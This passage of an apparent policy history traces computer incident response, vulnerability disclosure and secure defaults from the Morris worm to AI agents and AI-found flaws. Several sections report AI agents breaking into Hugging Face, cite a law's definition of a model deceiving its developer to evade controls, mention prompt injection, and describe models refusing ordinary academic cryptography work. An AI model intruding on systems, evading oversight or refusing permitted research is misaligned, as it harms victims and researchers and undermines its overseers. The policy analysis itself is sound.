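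The experience of the staff who monitored the ARPANET and Milnet also showed that people needed somewhere to report incidents. The staff could not distinguish the worm's traffic from routine activity, and nobody telephoned them about it until early on Thursday morning.

### The founding of CERT

A response team is a standing group that receives reports of computer security incidents and coordinates the response. Senior defence officials met on 14 November and endorsed the idea. The Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) proposed a national centre, staffed at all times, that could reach technical experts, investigators and senior decision makers. The National Computer Security Center and NIST, the government's standards institute, would design it together.

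DARPA was already starting something smaller at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The plan predated the break-in at MITRE later that month, though the break-in may have hurried DARPA along. The Defense Department's memo, which officials approved by telephone on 18 November, already mentions the SEI's prototype.

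Slayton and Clarke (2020) report in *Trusting Infrastructure*, a history of incident response, that the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) was announced on 6 December and received its first call that night. By the end of the week Richard Pethia, the manager in charge, had found four people to work on it part-time.

DARPA set up CERT with a narrow remit, to serve research users of the internet and to be a prototype for teams in other communities (DARPA, 1988). CERT was meant to coordinate outside experts, because no single organisation could know every kind of system. It had no power to make a site do anything. Other networks needed their own teams. The Defense Communications Agency soon opened a separate centre for users of its network, according to the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991).

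### Why trust between people did not scale

Most of CERT's first staff did not belong to the network of experts who had stopped the worm, and some had never worked in security. Mark Zajicek, an engineer, answered the phone, wrote down what callers told him and passed it to colleagues with the right technical knowledge. Pethia's administrative assistant, Georgia Killcrece, decided she could do that too, and later became a leader in helping other teams get started. Callers might not know the person who answered, so they had to trust CERT as an institution.

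That was manageable with one institution but harder with many. When the WANK worm appeared in October 1989, several sites analysed it separately, and small errors kept them from seeing that they all had the same program. In 1990, CERT and ten other teams formed an association to share information. It became the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) in 1992. Nine of its first eleven members were US government agencies. Not every member could be expected to know every newcomer, so a new team needed a nomination from an existing member and the approval of two thirds of the steering committee.

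In 1992 intruders used three universities in Brisbane to attack sites abroad, which put a large amount of research funding at risk. AusCERT's *Forming an Incident Response Team* (1995) recounts that the Australian government refused to pay for a response team, so the universities paid for one themselves and opened it in March 1993. The team "had no authority to act, it just existed," and it won acceptance slowly by helping sites with their problems.

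AusCERT, as the team became known, built a register of people it could reach at any hour. Its staff recommended asking each organisation's chief executive to name the contact, because the person who ran the network might lack the authority to make decisions in an emergency. They also advised getting permission in advance to share details such as the names of affected machines. Few sites registered at first, but more did after incidents in which AusCERT could not reach anyone.

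By September 1996 FIRST had 59 members, 39 percent of them commercial organisations. Some competed with one another or had promised their customers confidentiality. Members of FIRST and the internet's standards body responded by writing down how a team should behave. RFC 2350, published in June 1998, asked each team to state publicly whom it served, who had authorised it, which incidents it handled and how to contact it securely.

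However, having a written policy does not mean that a team follows it. When the Melissa worm spread in March 1999, FIRST needed almost four days to collect reports from its members and summarise what was happening worldwide. Klaus-Peter Kossakowski, who had helped write RFC 2350, recalled that "most of the global map was blank".

Slayton and Clarke describe what followed as a patchwork. European teams tried a central coordinator, EuroCERT, from 1997 to 1999, but some saw it as a competitor and the teams could not agree on what it should do. In 2000 they set up Trusted Introducer, a service that listed known teams and, for a fee, checked whether they met agreed standards. By 2006 it had listed 92 teams and accredited 48. Teams in Asia and the Pacific formed their own association in 2003, partly because they needed help translating reports during incidents.

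Encryption software worked worldwide. It let teams that had never met confirm that a message was genuine, which MIT and Berkeley had struggled to do in 1988. Automatic exchange of incident data was less successful because the shared format allowed so many options that teams had to negotiate a further agreement before they could use it.

These arrangements only partly replaced personal trust. People could use them to check who had sent a message and whether a team met minimum standards, but they still shared sensitive information most readily with colleagues they had met. The organisers of a European training course added a social evening because participants wanted time to get to know one another.

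### The Conficker Working Group

Twenty years after the Morris worm, the response to Conficker again depended on people who already knew one another. The US Department of Homeland Security later commissioned a review of their work, the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011). The review is frank, but it is largely the working group's opinion of itself, because it draws on interviews with 15 members, who also commented on a draft.

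The members were proudest of keeping the worm's author from using the infected machines for a major attack. At first the group had to block 250 of the worm's web addresses a day. A new version was due to start using 50,000 a day on 1 April 2009, which left the group less than three weeks to arrange help from over 100 countries. ICANN, which coordinates internet names, waived its fees, and most of the national registries cooperated although nobody could force them to.

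This method left almost no room for error. Even blocking 99.99 percent of 50,000 addresses would have left five open every day. In March the group had missed a few of the earlier addresses, and the author used them to update nearly a million machines. Some members thought two or three paid staff might have prevented such mistakes, since volunteers with other jobs did most of the work and many became exhausted.

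Members called the effort to clean infected computers a "complete failure". They had contacted internet providers mostly through personal acquaintances, and some thought the task had been impossible from the start. Contact with the government was also poor. People had recognised the danger by January, but staff from US-CERT, the federal government's response team, did not join the group's mailing list until mid-March. Members complained that they gave the government information and received little back.

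The group could block addresses because a limited number of registries controlled them. Cleaning infected computers depended on millions of owners, many of whom did not know their machines were infected. AI agents are similarly divided between those that run on models a company hosts and those that run on models anyone can download.

### A response team's work, step by step

A response team first needs someone to report the incident. Anyone can report an attack by an AI agent to an existing team, but the victim may not know which company to contact about the agent, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026. A contact register like AusCERT's would help. The few companies that run the most capable models could each name someone who is available at any hour and has the authority to stop a test. This wouldn't require a new law.

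The team then checks that the report is true and works out what happened. In 1988, staff at Lawrence Livermore patched one computer and reconnected it to see whether the worm would return, and it did. An AI agent may behave differently each time it runs, so rerunning it gives weaker evidence than a record of the original run. The victim's logs contain the agent's actions, but the instructions it received and its written reasoning may be stored only on the computers of whoever ran it.

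OpenAI kept such records and chose to give some of them to outside reviewers. A response team would have had no power to demand them or prevent their deletion. Participants in the 1988 review recommended involving law enforcement early because responding to an attack produces evidence. For an agent, that evidence should include its instructions, its reasoning, the tools it could use and the exact model version. Companies could agree to keep this evidence, but only a legal duty would bind those that refuse.

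**Finding those affected.** Every machine infected by the Morris worm ran the same program, and the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory wrote software to search its computers for that program. An AI agent might not leave a common program behind, but its operator may have a record of every system it contacted, which no one had for the Morris worm. OpenAI, for example, found the accounts its agents had used on four other services. This step could therefore be easier than in 1988, but only once the response team knows who the operator is.

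Identifying the operator is the hardest part. The victim sees network addresses and accounts, which the agent may have taken from someone else. A model's developer can search its own records for matching activity, but the team would have to ask each developer in turn. If the model runs on private computers, its developer may have no records. Stoll had a similar problem tracing his intruder through telephone companies and police forces in two countries. A legal power to make developers search their records quickly would help with models they host, but not with downloaded ones.

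**Warning people** is the function that carries over most easily to AI agents. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has warned about attack tools that use AI agents to automate parts of an intrusion. By November, CISA had responded to "numerous" such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Agents are slower than worms like Slammer, so a warning sent within hours may still arrive in time, though fixing a single vulnerability may not be enough to stop them.

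**Coordinating a fix.** If an agent has exploited a software flaw, the software's maker still has to patch it, but somebody must also stop the agent. The company that hosts the model can end the run, the operator can switch the agent off, and other services can cancel the accounts it uses. A response team can only ask them to act. The response to Conficker showed that asking can work when a limited number of organisations have control and are willing to help, though some national registries later withdrew. A power to order an agent's operator to stop would help when a company hesitates. It would achieve little against an anonymous operator using a downloaded model. In that case the team would have to rely on internet providers and the owners of the machines.

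Response teams publish advisories so that other people can protect themselves. People who work with AI agents also need to know what instructions and safeguards an agent had, which its developer may prefer to keep secret. FIRST's members dealt with a similar conflict by discussing incidents more openly in closed meetings than in public. That arrangement could work among AI developers too, but outsiders would depend on what the members decided to release.

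### Teams and sharing centres for AI

The SEI announced a separate team for AI in November 2023. Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team* describes the team's job as analysing and responding to security incidents that involve AI, and leading research into how to handle them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024) adds that the founders wanted it to coordinate action by the wider community. CERT took on much the same role in 1988. The role does not by itself give the team any power over the companies that run AI models.

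CISA's information-sharing playbook (2025) explains how companies can voluntarily report AI incidents and flaws, and what the agency does with the reports. The *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, is a guide to handling AI incidents.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a dedicated AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the national cyber director's office were to create it. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a CISA official still described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date.

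Many industries already have sharing centres of this kind, and IT-ISAC, the one for information technology, would prefer the government to use them (*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*). Their members have had years to learn to trust one another, and Slayton and Clarke's history helps show why that is an advantage. But a bank and a hospital that belong to different centres could each report part of the same agent's activity, as the sites that analysed the WANK worm did in 1989. Some group would still have to compare the reports and ask the AI developers about them.

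Companies also worry about the legal consequences of sharing threat information. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* notes that a new federal council for discussing threats lacks the liability protections of its predecessor. Members of the Conficker group had raised similar concerns about antitrust law, and participants in the 1988 review had also asked for legal protection. By mid-November 2026, the main US law on sharing cybersecurity information, passed in 2015, was close to expiring. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) describes a federal task force discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks.

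### Money and staff

Response teams have rarely had enough people. AusCERT's staff described teams everywhere as under-funded, under-staffed and overworked. They estimated that one full-time technician could comfortably take on one new incident a day while keeping 20 others open, and that a team on call around the clock needed at least three people. The Software Engineering Institute told Congress in 1996 that it had handled over 7,600 incidents since 1988. That is about 1,000 a year, or four each working day, which would occupy four technicians by AusCERT's estimate. Ten times as many reports would need forty technicians, unless AI took over some of the analysis, as it did at Hugging Face.

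CERT's coordination centre still belongs to the SEI, which depends largely on federal money. CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and its place in AI policy is uncertain. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August proposal to put CISA in charge of protecting AI models and data centres. But the White House left CISA out of its AI task force. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) thought leaving it out could make it harder for the task force to work with critical infrastructure operators.

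In December, Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology asked Congress to "shore up our institutions" (Leiserson 2026, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*). The request is reasonable even if AI agents turn out to need no special treatment, because CISA is already responding to attacks that use them.

### Duties to report

Most of these arrangements are voluntary, but lawmakers have begun to require reports from AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, sets a 72-hour limit and was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The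 European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

The definitions leave gaps. California's law covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The intrusion at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it probably would not have qualified on the first ground, and the second would have required someone to judge how dangerous the agents' behaviour was. A victim might reasonably want a report of any break-in by an agent, even if nobody was hurt.

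The deadlines in California and New York also start only when the developer learns of the incident. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so even with a 72-hour limit, the report could have come 12 days after the first break-in. A deadline is much more useful if the developer also has a duty to monitor its agents.

All three laws place these duties on the developers of large models. Someone who downloads a smaller model and uses it to attack a company has no comparable duty, and would probably ignore one. Reports about such agents will have to come from victims and the services the agents use, which is how response teams have learned of most attacks since 1988.

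The AI Act gives the Commission some of the powers that response teams lack. The Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. But these are a regulator's powers over a product, and a team trying to stop one agent within hours needs a faster procedure. That procedure needs a named contact at the company, an obligation to preserve the records, and an authority that can order the run to end if the company will not end it.

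## Disclosing flaws, from mailing lists to AI-found vulnerabilities

Response teams can act only on flaws that somebody reports, and in 1988 people disagreed about whether reporting them was wise. The researchers who analyzed the Morris worm faced a similar question within days, because the code they reconstructed showed how to break into thousands of machines. At the review meeting on 8 November, they agreed not to release it to the general public. According to Spafford, they felt that the worm used too many little-known techniques and that its code would give attackers a framework for building another.

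Spafford thought the decision was well intended but could serve "only as a delaying tactic". A month later he knew of at least eleven reconstructed versions and was sure that at least ten times as many existed or were in progress. Vendors also had good reason to want the code, to check that they had closed every hole. In his first report he described the worm's behaviour in detail and supplied patches, but left out almost all the source code. In his second, written after patches had circulated widely, he printed some of the commands the worm had sent and argued that restricting information would not stop a determined attacker and would leave fewer people able to help defend against one.

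He was right that the code could not stay secret, but a delay can be useful if people use the time to fix flaws. Several vendors were slow to supply patches, so their customers had some reason to welcome the delay.

### Closed lists, Bugtraq and deadlines

Over the next few years, experts discussed new flaws mainly on closed mailing lists, which admitted only people the members trusted. CERT told vendors about the flaws it heard of, but usually published nothing until a patch was ready, and even then gave few details. This secrecy kept flaws from intruders who did not already know about them. It also let vendors take as long as they liked to fix a flaw, and left administrators outside the lists unaware that they were exposed.

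In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list for publishing full details of security flaws, whether or not a patch existed. Supporters of this practice, known as full disclosure, argued that intruders already traded such information, so secrecy mostly kept it from administrators. They also argued that vendors fixed flaws quickly only when their customers could read about them. Opponents replied that posts also revealed flaws to many people who could not have found them on their own, and that most users never read Bugtraq.

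As more people published flaws, it became hard to tell whether two reports described the same one. MITRE launched Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) in 1999 to give each publicly known flaw a single number. An administrator could then check whether a patch fixed the flaw she had read about. A CVE number identifies a flaw but does not show how urgent it is.

In October 2000, CERT adopted a compromise: it would tell the vendor first and publish the flaw 45 days after the initial report, even without a patch. It could publish earlier or later in special cases, such as when intruders were already using a flaw or when an established standard had to change. Telling the vendor first and publishing after a fix or an agreed time is now called coordinated disclosure. An international standard published in 2014, ISO/IEC 29147, gives companies guidance on receiving reports and publishing advisories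 but does not set a deadline.

The best-known deadline is the 90 days that Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has given vendors to fix a flaw since 2014. After the team published flaws that Apple and Microsoft had not fixed in time, it added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch already scheduled, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). Under the rules in Google Project Zero (2019), if a vendor releases a fix within 90 days, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, to give users time to install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, those rules shorten the 90 days to seven.

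In July 2025 the team began a trial of a new disclosure policy. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team announces which product is affected and when the deadline expires, but not how the flaw works. People who build on the product then know to expect a fix. Willis (2025), who announced the change, said it would also cover flaws found by Big Sleep, Google's AI-based project.

### Whether publication makes people safer

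Deadlines are based on the claim that vendors respond to publicity, and there is good evidence for it. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT and a public database of flaws. It found that once a flaw became public, a vendor that had not yet patched it was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. Vendors also responded faster to more severe flaws.

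But a patch protects only the people who install it, and comparing the new version of a program with the old one can help attackers find the flaw. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* that attacks jumped when a vendor patched a previously secret flaw, then gradually declined. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks.

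The Witty worm of 2004 shows how bad that jump can be. It attacked firewall software whose maker had a fix ready when the flaw was announced, as coordinated disclosure recommends, yet the worm appeared a day later. A longer deadline for the maker would not have helped the victims, who needed more time to install the patch. Withholding the technical details might have delayed the worm's author, but the patch itself would still have been a clue to the flaw.

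Slammer's victims had six months to install a patch but did not. The evidence therefore supports disclosure deadlines as a way to get patches written, but deadlines do little to get them installed. Most of the worms of the early 2000s infected machines whose owners had not installed an available patch.

### Flaws that governments keep

Governments sometimes find a flaw and choose not to tell the maker, as the NSA did with the one that WannaCry later used. In the United States, officials decide such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the government published in 2017. They weigh the intelligence that a flaw could provide against the harm to the public if somebody else found it. Soghoian (2026), a privacy and security specialist, argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this weighing is biased.

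Keeping a flaw secret is easier to defend if nobody else is likely to find it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of about 200 secret flaws, estimated that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7 percent of them within a year. If that rate stayed constant, about a quarter would become public within five years. The estimate leaves out attackers who find a flaw and also keep it secret. It also predates AI models that can search large amounts of software cheaply, which makes it more likely that two people will find the same flaw. A secret can also leak, as the NSA's attack did, however unlikely others are to find the flaw themselves.

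### More flaws than people can fix

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that in the first weeks the company and about 50 partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000.

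At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme, much like members of the closed lists around 1990. Anthropic dropped this rule in May, Quartz (2026) reported, citing Reuters. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* notes lawmakers' concern that such limits would hinder defenders elsewhere. Their concern was reasonable, because many companies use the same components and a flaw one partner finds may affect hundreds of others.

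Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain many of them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to an open-source security mailing list, copies the totals for May. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) gives the totals for November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
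| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over these 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw. At least 967 of the flaws reported by 22 May still had no known patch in November, long after the usual 90 days. That minimum assumes all 532 new patches went to those flaws.

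These figures overstate the problem somewhat. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' request, so they may include false alarms. It also misses some patches that maintainers release without announcing them. But the model had produced 37,966 possible flaws by November, and most had not reached anyone who could fix them. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94 percent real. Anthropic says it also has limited capacity to check and report findings.

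Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches suspicious, objected to Anthropic's withholding of details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The security company VulnCheck calculated that maintainers had fixed only 0.8 percent of the findings five months into the project, but it divided by all of the model's unchecked findings. About 7 percent of the findings on Anthropic's public ledger at that time had fixes, which is a fairer measure of how maintainers were coping but still a poor result.

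The ledger partly answers Schneier's objection. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. A match shows that the company did not rewrite the finding afterwards, but outsiders still have to wait for the details to judge whether the flaw is real or serious.

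Companies repaired their own code much faster. Anthropic says business customers used another Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and that they were faster partly because they did not have to go through volunteers and a disclosure process. Arora and colleagues had found that open-source developers patched faster than commercial vendors. That may still be true of a single report, but it doesn't much help a volunteer who receives dozens at once.

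The strain extends beyond Anthropic's reports. CVE Program (2026) summarises a July forum for which more than 700 people registered. Participants described duplicates, false positives and AI-written reports so long that real flaws were hard to recognise. Some companies received reports from outsiders of flaws they had found themselves months earlier. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued against calling any of this an apocalypse. He said the number of CVEs is growing partly because people are documenting flaws they used to miss, and that only a small fraction need urgent action.

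Gamblin is right that the count is a poor measure of danger, but somebody still has to decide which flaws are in that small fraction. Until April 2026, the US standards institute, NIST, aimed to analyse every CVE entry for its National Vulnerability Database. It now concentrates on the most dangerous flaws. SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026) reports that submissions grew by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025 and were nearly a third higher in early 2026 than a year before. Vectra AI's *CVE explained* counts 48,185 new entries in 2025, or 132 a day. The numbering system nearly lost its federal funding that year, and CISA stepped in at the last minute, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026).

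### Shorter deadlines and slower reports

Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they need time to write patches, but Anthropic is shortening its disclosure deadline. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces the 90-day deadline with 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting with reports made on or after 1 January 2027. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days.

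Hurrying makes sense because if one model can find a flaw, a model that somebody else controls can probably find it too. Keeping the flaw quiet for 90 days therefore protects users less than it once did. AI also reduces the time and cost of turning a known flaw into an attack. Witty's author needed only a day in 2004, and more people may soon be able to work that fast.

But the pressure of a deadline helps most when a vendor has programmers it can move from other work. A volunteer with a job and forty reports cannot hire anyone. If he misses the deadline, publication exposes his users without producing a patch. Anthropic tries to prevent this by agreeing on a pace with each project before sending many reports and including a suggested patch where it can. These measures probably help a small project more than the deadline does. Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation told the CVE forum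 that companies that depend on open-source software should supply expertise and patches as well as reports.

AI can also write some of the patches. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One told the forum that about 80 percent of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no changes, though people still reviewed them. His engineers could spend longer debating whether a flaw was exploitable than fixing it. A bank that frequently updates its own systems can work this way. Other panellists, however, had seen AI identify a real flaw but propose a weak fix.

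The 30 days that Anthropic and Google both leave between a patch and the full details are harder to justify than before. In an open-source project the patch is public, and a capable model can examine it for the flaw it fixes as soon as it appears. The delay still hinders less capable attackers, but users cannot count on having a month to install the patch. Prompt, automatic installation matters more now than in 2004, even though NotPetya and Shai-Hulud showed that attackers can also use automatic installation.

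### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it. The companies said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer algorithms designed to withstand future quantum computers.

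*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reconstructs the confusing week before the announcement. On Monday, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards, but independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On Wednesday, the NSA called for immediately speeding up the move to those same standards because of other discoveries that AI companies had disclosed privately. The same day, US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin plunged, and many people confused the published research with the secret findings.

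Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that the lack of information led to increasingly dire speculation. Outsiders could not tell whether the weaknesses broke an algorithm or only reduced its margin of safety. Experts tried to infer which algorithms were affected from those flagged in the NSA's guidance. Soghoian collected several of their guesses and feared that panic would lead to rushed upgrades that took important systems down.

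The usual rules fit this case badly because no vendor can patch a weakness in the underlying mathematics. Everyone who uses the algorithm has to replace it, and even Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. CERT's 2000 policy allowed for exceptions when an established standard had to change, as it does here. The companies therefore had strong reasons to withhold their methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, did disclose attacks on cryptography that the company's models had found, but those attacks did not affect any system in use.

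Withholding the algorithms' names is harder to judge. Naming them would help attackers choose a target, but it would also help an organisation with thousands of systems decide which to replace first. Experts were guessing the names within days, so secrecy may not offer protection for long. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too. If the companies had set a date for naming the algorithms, even a distant one, everyone would have known how long they had.

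It also matters whom the companies told. Coordinated disclosure normally starts with the maker, and for US civilian cryptography the closest equivalent is NIST, which sets the standards. But the NSA took the lead in public. It protects government systems but also breaks other people's codes, so it could benefit from a weakness that remains in use. The companies wrote that the weaknesses "have always existed", and Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of them. Only people with access to classified information could answer that. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, and to have NIST speak for it publicly.

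The argument soon moved from publishing results to doing the research at all. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA had already shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and had proposed security clearances and a "first look" at findings for any work that continued, whereas the Financial Times had described a request to pause. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026), written for a technology policy think tank, argued that such limits could leave Americans more exposed. The companies also opposed slowing legitimate research, though they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

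Those safeguards may affect academics first. In the essay *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, the cryptographer Grubbs (2026) accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but warns of a catastrophe for public research. He reports that models were refusing to help colleagues with ordinary academic work that they would have assisted with only weeks earlier. In July, commercial models similarly refused to analyse Hugging Face's attack records. A government can avoid these restrictions by using its own models, but a university usually cannot. This could shrink the pool of expertise, as Spafford feared. Giving approved researchers access would reduce the harm, provided that the codebreaking agency does not choose them.

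### Flaws in AI models themselves

Developers can make some weaknesses in AI models, such as prompt injection, harder to exploit but cannot eliminate them. A useful report therefore has to state how often the attack succeeded, because an attack that works once in five tries needs a different response from one that works once in a thousand.

The same weakness may also affect several models, because developers train them in similar ways and many products run on the same one. If the researcher tells only one developer, its public fix could alert attackers to the weakness in other models. She would have to tell all the affected developers at about the same time, and she may not know who they are. Under its policy for flaws in other people's software, Anthropic similarly aims to give every maintainer the information they need before a flaw that affects many projects becomes public. For models,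 a response team could notify the developers better than a single researcher or a competitor could.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can respond quickly to a weakness, because it can change the model for every user at once without waiting for anyone to install a patch. If people have downloaded the model, the developer cannot recall the old copies, and publishing the weakness may leave those copies exposed for as long as anyone uses them.

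Companies set stricter disclosure rules for others than for themselves. Anthropic gives other people's software a fixed deadline, but its reporting rules on the platform HackerOne ask people who find flaws in Anthropic's own systems not to reveal that the flaws exist until it gives written permission. It says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. But the request sets no date for giving permission, which leaves Anthropic the same freedom to delay that led people to start Bugtraq. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) likewise covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other companies' software. AI developers could reasonably accept the kind of deadline for their own products that they expect volunteers to meet.

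It still makes sense to tell an AI model's maker about a flaw first, because the maker can often reduce the danger quickly. But a complete fix may never come, so it does not make sense to wait for one before publishing. People who find flaws could agree to withhold the exact text that makes an attack work, while publishing the kind of weakness, the models it affects and what users can do in the meantime. Britain's NCSC already does something like this in its guidance on prompt injection.

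## Safe defaults, from Unix hosts to AI agents

A disclosure deadline can get a patch written, but the patch does not help people who never install it. A default applies to everyone who doesn't change it, which in security is most people. To change a setting, a user has to know that it exists, understand what it does and find the time. Spafford noted in 2003 that most people who ran internet computers in 1988 were professionals with a background in computing. By 2003 most had little or no such background, so whoever chose the default settings in effect decided how safe their machines were.

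The Sasser worm of 2004 shows how much one setting can matter. Windows XP included a firewall that could block the worm, but Microsoft shipped it switched off. *The exploits are running wild sasser*, a post on a Microsoft blog, told readers that Sasser would have no effect if they had turned the firewall on. Sasser infected half a million or more systems, including XP machines that the firewall could have protected.

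### How the settings of 1988 retreated

The open password file was the easiest of the old settings to replace. In 1989 Spafford recommended moving the scrambled passwords to a hidden file that only administrators could read, as some versions of Unix already did. A trusted program would check each password and pause for half a second to a second before answering. At one guess a second, trying every word in a 250,000-word dictionary would take almost three days, compared with the five minutes implied by Morris and Thompson's 1979 figures. By 2003 every modern version of Unix had a hidden file. Users had no reason to object, since they typed the same passwords as before.

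Trusted-host logins lasted much longer because people liked them. Spafford thought stopping another similar worm required removing the mechanism, but he also listed its removal among the changes that might not be "advantageous to the end-user". He saw promise in Kerberos, an MIT system that issued temporary keys, so an intruder who took over a machine would no longer find permanent permissions in its files.

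Most sites eventually replaced the old login programs with SSH, which Tatu Ylönen wrote in 1995 after someone collected passwords from his university's network in Helsinki. SSH encrypts the connection and checks the identity of the machine at the other end. Users can also log in with a cryptographic key instead of a password, so moving between machines remained almost as easy as before. But Spafford found in 2003 that the old programs were still available on many systems, and that users who did not understand the risk were still enabling them.

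SSH made trust between machines harder to fake than it had been with trusted hosts, but somebody still had to withdraw that trust when it was no longer needed. People left unprotected keys on one machine that gave access to many others and forgot about them, much as Stanford's experts had forgotten their permission files in 1986.

Unneeded network services were also slow to disappear. Spafford reported in 2003 that Apple's Mac OS X ran none by default, while a standard installation of Windows ran several. Apple's choice showed that a company could sell a system to ordinary users with these services off.

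### Microsoft's change of course

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates sent every Microsoft employee a memo on "trustworthy computing". Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) attributes the memo to a series of attacks that included Code Red and ILOVEYOU. Gates wrote that when the company had to choose between adding features and resolving security problems, it should choose security. According to eWeek's *Microsofts About-Face*, he also wanted products to emphasise security "right out of the box", which meant changing their defaults.

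Reactions were wary. Gates's example of good work was a change that stopped the mail program Outlook from launching harmful attachments automatically. The Register objected that it had taken years of public humiliation to get Microsoft to make that change. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) argued that Microsoft had to earn trust and that people should judge it by what it did.

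Microsoft committed substantial resources to security. A USENIX conference slide, *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, cites a newspaper report that 7,000 programmers would stop development that February for security training. The company also began requiring security checks throughout software development. Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) says that teams working on other products complained that these rules had been designed around Windows. But training programmers does not repair software that customers already have, and Slammer and Blaster both appeared in 2003, the year after the memo.

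In October 2003 Microsoft began releasing its patches together on the second Tuesday of each month. *Anyone Else Seeing this Error?* (Jenkins, Kalligeros et al., 2020) gives the usual explanation for that choice, which is that administrators could spend Monday fixing whatever had broken over the weekend. The schedule made patching easier to plan, but attackers adapted by studying each month's patches, and administrators call the following day "Exploit Wednesday".

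The defaults themselves changed in August 2004 with Service Pack 2, a large free update to Windows XP. It turned on an improved firewall and made automatic updates the default, so users had to opt out of them instead of opting in. The new update setting may not have reached everyone who installed the service pack, since US-CERT's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004) still urged people to enable automatic updates.

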